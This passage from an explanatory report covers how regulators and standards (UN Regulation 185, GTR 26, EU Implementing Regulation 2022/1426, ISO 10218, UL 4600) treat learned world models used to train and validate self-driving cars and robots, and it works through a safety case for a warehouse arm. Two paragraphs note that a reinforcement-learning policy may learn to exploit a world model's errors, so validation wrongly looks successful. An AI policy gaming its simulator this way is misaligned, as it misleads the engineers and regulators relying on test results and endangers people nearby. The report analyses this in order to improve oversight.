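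This works only if the car uses the world model while driving. If the policy was trained inside the model, the car's log contains no predictions from it, and the evidence is in the training records. Investigators would have to look for generated rollouts in which cyclists wrongly wait, train another policy without them and compare the two policies. That is possible only if the company has kept the rollouts or can generate them again. If the company used the world model only for testing, the model didn't cause the dangerous behaviour but may have failed to reveal it.

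Neither Waymo's announcement nor the regulatory documents discussed below describe an investigation that traced harm to a world model's error. None of them is an accident report, so such cases may still exist. Without logs of the model's predictions, investigators could also easily attribute such an error to "the software".

### The UN rules on automated driving

In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for automated driving systems, in two versions. UN Regulation No. 185 will bind the countries that apply it, which recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for a wider group of countries that includes the United States and China. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that each country in this wider group decides whether and how to adopt the template.

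The binding version is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) predicted that this would take about a month, but the legal procedure takes longer. The United Nations (2026) notified the member countries on 30 July, and the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object within six months of the notice.

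In the United States, NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) asked for public comments on the draft, but adoption at the UN doesn't change US law. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says the country will almost certainly not copy the text into its own regulations. China has its own mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, an archive of regulators' documents, it applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028.

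Both UN versions rely on a safety case, a structured argument that links claims about safety to evidence. The manufacturer must show that its system drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human. It must also have an audited process for managing safety, record safety data in the vehicle, and monitor and report problems after launch. Sidley notes that the draft set no numerical performance thresholds. Japan's representative likewise explains, in meeting records collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), that the rules depend less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on these processes.

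Manufacturers can use simulation as evidence alongside track tests and driving on public roads. According to Sidley, the simulation must be credible and its limitations understood, and authorities can ask for demonstrations or further tests. But regulators are still working out the details of virtual testing for vehicles more generally. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) reports that a workshop in May listed uncertainties, safety margins and levels of credibility among the points that still need agreement.

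### When a simulation counts as credible

The EU's own rules for fully automated vehicles show in more detail what a credibility test can involve. The requirements below come from the original 2022 text of Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended that regulation in March. The manufacturer has to:

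- define what the simulation is for and the driving conditions in which its results count
- compare simulated with real results, for example the car's position over time or the moment it starts to brake, and justify the difference it tolerates
- store every version used to produce evidence for approval, and trace each result to its version
- measure how much the results of a random model vary, and be able to repeat any run exactly
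- find out which parameters affect the results most, estimate the uncertainty and add safety margins where necessary
- show that the people who check and use the simulation are competent, and explain its confidence in components from outside suppliers

The acceptable difference between simulation and reality depends on the test. Suppose the simulated car starts braking 0.2 seconds earlier than the real one. At 50 kilometres per hour, the real car travels another 2.8 metres in that time. The extra distance doesn't matter if the simulated car stops ten metres short of a pedestrian, but if it stops two metres short, the real car would hit the pedestrian.

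Approval can't rest on simulation alone. The authority has to carry out or witness a minimum set of physical tests that match the vehicle's operating conditions. These include a pedestrian dummy crossing at 5 kilometres per hour and a cyclist dummy crossing at 15.

After approval, the manufacturer has to report serious crashes without delay and submit a yearly report showing that the vehicle's performance on the road is consistent with the assessment before its launch. The yearly report also checks the simulation indirectly, because if the simulator made the car look too safe, the car should perform worse on the road than the assessment predicted. However, this check only works for problems common enough to appear in a year of driving.

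### Where a learned simulator fits poorly

Most of these requirements suit a simulator built from separate parts. Engineers can measure how the simulated brakes or lidar differ from the real ones, correct a parameter and test again. The regulation therefore suggests validating the models of the environment, the sensors and the vehicle separately before testing them together. A world model may generate the road, the other drivers and the sensor data in a single network, so there is no separate lidar model to validate. Engineers can still check the lidar output against recordings, but retraining the network to correct it may also change how the simulated drivers behave.

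The search for the most influential parameters has a similar problem. In a physics simulator, one such parameter might be the friction between tyre and road. A world model has billions of parameters, and few of them mean anything by themselves. Engineers can instead vary the inputs, such as the starting image, the driving commands and the random noise, and measure how much the outcome changes. This shows how sensitive the model is to those inputs, but not whether it represents friction correctly.

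The regulation also calls for a simulation to perform the same way outside the scenarios used to validate it. A learned model may not do so. Google DeepMind's predictions of robot performance, for example, were least reliable when the robot had to pick up an unfamiliar object. The Waymo World Model has the same difficulty, because engineers most want to use it for situations the fleet has never recorded.

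Making a random rollout repeatable is one of the easier requirements to meet. The developer can store the model's weights, the starting data, the random seed and the software and hardware settings. It is harder for a car maker to explain why it trusts an outside supplier of a pretrained video model, because the car maker may not know which videos the model was trained on or whether anyone filtered out crashes, as Google filtered out unsafe content for Veo.

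The largest gap is that the credibility test applies only to simulations used to validate a vehicle, so it doesn't cover a world model used only to train the driving policy. The authority then assesses the finished policy like any other. This is reasonable if the other tests are good enough, but a policy trained by reinforcement learning may have learned to exploit errors in the world model that nobody thought to test for.

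If the world model used to train the policy also helps validate it, a comparison on fixed scenarios is not enough, because the same errors can make the policy look successful. The regulation tells assessors to consider how strongly simulated results influence the driving system, so they could demand more evidence in this case. Measuring the exploitability gap between predicted and real performance would be a suitable requirement, but it isn't among the regulation's examples of validation measures.

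### Standards for robots and other machines

In the EU, factory and warehouse robots fall under the Machinery Regulation, which was adopted in 2023 and replaces an older directive from 20 January 2027. Its strictest approval procedure, which requires an outside assessor, covers machine-learning systems with "self-evolving behaviour" that perform a safety function. A robot arm may fall into this category if a learned monitor has to detect people and stop the arm, but not if the learned part only decides how to pick up boxes and a conventional device keeps people safe. The wording leaves it unclear whether a network that stops learning before it is sold counts as self-evolving.

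ISO 10218:2025 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. One part covers the robot, and the other covers the complete installation, including grippers, fences and nearby machines. It sets requirements for safety functions such as emergency stops and speed limits, which have to work whichever program moves the arm. The standard therefore suits learned policies well when these functions can prevent the harm, but it offers less protection when the harm comes from the task itself, such as when the arm crushes a container of bleach at a permitted speed.

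UL 4600 is a voluntary US standard for autonomous products, including vehicles. Like the UN rules, it requires a safety case and leaves the choice of tests largely to the developer. The developer must also have the safety case independently assessed. This approach makes it easier to include evidence from a world model, but the result depends heavily on whether the assessor recognises a weak argument.

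### A safety argument for a warehouse arm

A hypothetical robot arm moves boxes from a conveyor belt onto a stack. Its policy learned from demonstrations and then from reinforcement learning in a world model. The company wants to claim that the arm is unlikely to injure anyone when it works within these limits:

- The boxes weigh at most 5 kilograms and belong to types included in the tests.
- The arm moves no faster than 1 metre per second.
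- The stack is no higher than 1.5 metres.
- Nobody is near the arm while it moves.

The company can't rely on the policy to stay within these limits. A separate safety controller enforces the speed limit, and a barcode reader rejects unknown boxes. A laser scanner monitors the floor around the arm and triggers the safety controller to cut power to the motors when someone comes too close. This stop function doesn't use the policy's cameras or the world model, so an error in either can't disable it.

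The scanner has to detect people early enough for the arm to stop before they can reach it. Suppose the arm takes half a second to stop, including the scanner's response time. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.8 metres in that time. Adding 0.85 metres for an outstretched hand gives a boundary 1.65 metres beyond the arm's reach. If a box slips out of the gripper 1.5 metres above the floor while the arm is moving at full speed, it lands about 0.55 metres further on, well inside the boundary, though it might slide or bounce. A full-height stack that topples in one piece reaches about 1.5 metres.

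The company then needs evidence for each hazard.

| Hazard | Protection | Main evidence | Use of the world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arm hits a person | Scanner and safety controller | Stop tests from every side, with the heaviest box | None |
| A box flies out of the gripper | Speed limit and boundary | Drop tests on the real arm | Suggesting grasps that may slip |
| The gripper crushes a box and its contents leak | Force limit in the gripper | Force measurements for every type of box | None, because it predicts only images |
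| The stack falls over | Height limit, boundary and a careful policy | Trials on the real arm | Finding stacks that may fall |
| The arm restarts with someone beside it | Restart button outside the boundary, with a clear view of the arm | Inspection and tests | None |

The world model saves the most work on falling stacks. The company can use it to compare several policies and search for arrangements that make them fail, then physically build the worst ones. To show that fewer than one pick in 1,000 topples a stack, the company still needs about 3,000 real picks without a fall, using the mix of boxes and stacks that the arm will handle at work. At ten seconds each, these picks take a little over eight hours plus resetting time, so the company has little reason to rely on simulated trials for this figure.

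The operating limits are probably the weakest part of this argument. A wet box may pass the barcode check but slip or tear, and workers may stack boxes by hand in ways the tests didn't include. The company should therefore record every dropped box and fallen stack, along with the images and the policy's actions, even when nobody gets hurt. If falls become more frequent than expected from the tests, the company has to stop relying on the old figure.

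The tests the company has to repeat after an update depend on what changed. If it improves the world model but doesn't change the policy, the arm behaves exactly as before, so the real trials remain valid. But the company has to compare the new model's predictions with recorded outcomes, including failures, before using it for further tests.

If the company also retrains the policy in the new model, the arm's behaviour is untested. For vehicles, a document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs treats a retrained system as a new version that needs fresh validation and assessment, and the same approach makes sense here. The company should first run the new policy slowly with nobody nearby and compare its real success rate with the predicted one. It then has to repeat the 3,000 picks, the drop tests and the force measurements. The scanner tests remain valid if the speed, weight, reach and safety controller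 are unchanged. If the arm moved at 2 metres per second, a slipping box would land about 1.1 metres away and the arm would take longer to stop, so the company would also have to recalculate the boundary.

This argument works because the world model doesn't have to keep anyone safe, but the arm must stop whenever somebody comes close. If the company wants people to work beside the moving arm, it could use conventional safety functions to limit the arm's speed and force. If it wants the arm to keep its speed and avoid people by predicting their movements, the prediction becomes a safety function. The company would then have to show how often the model misses a hand, and 3,000 successful picks in an empty area would provide no evidence of that.
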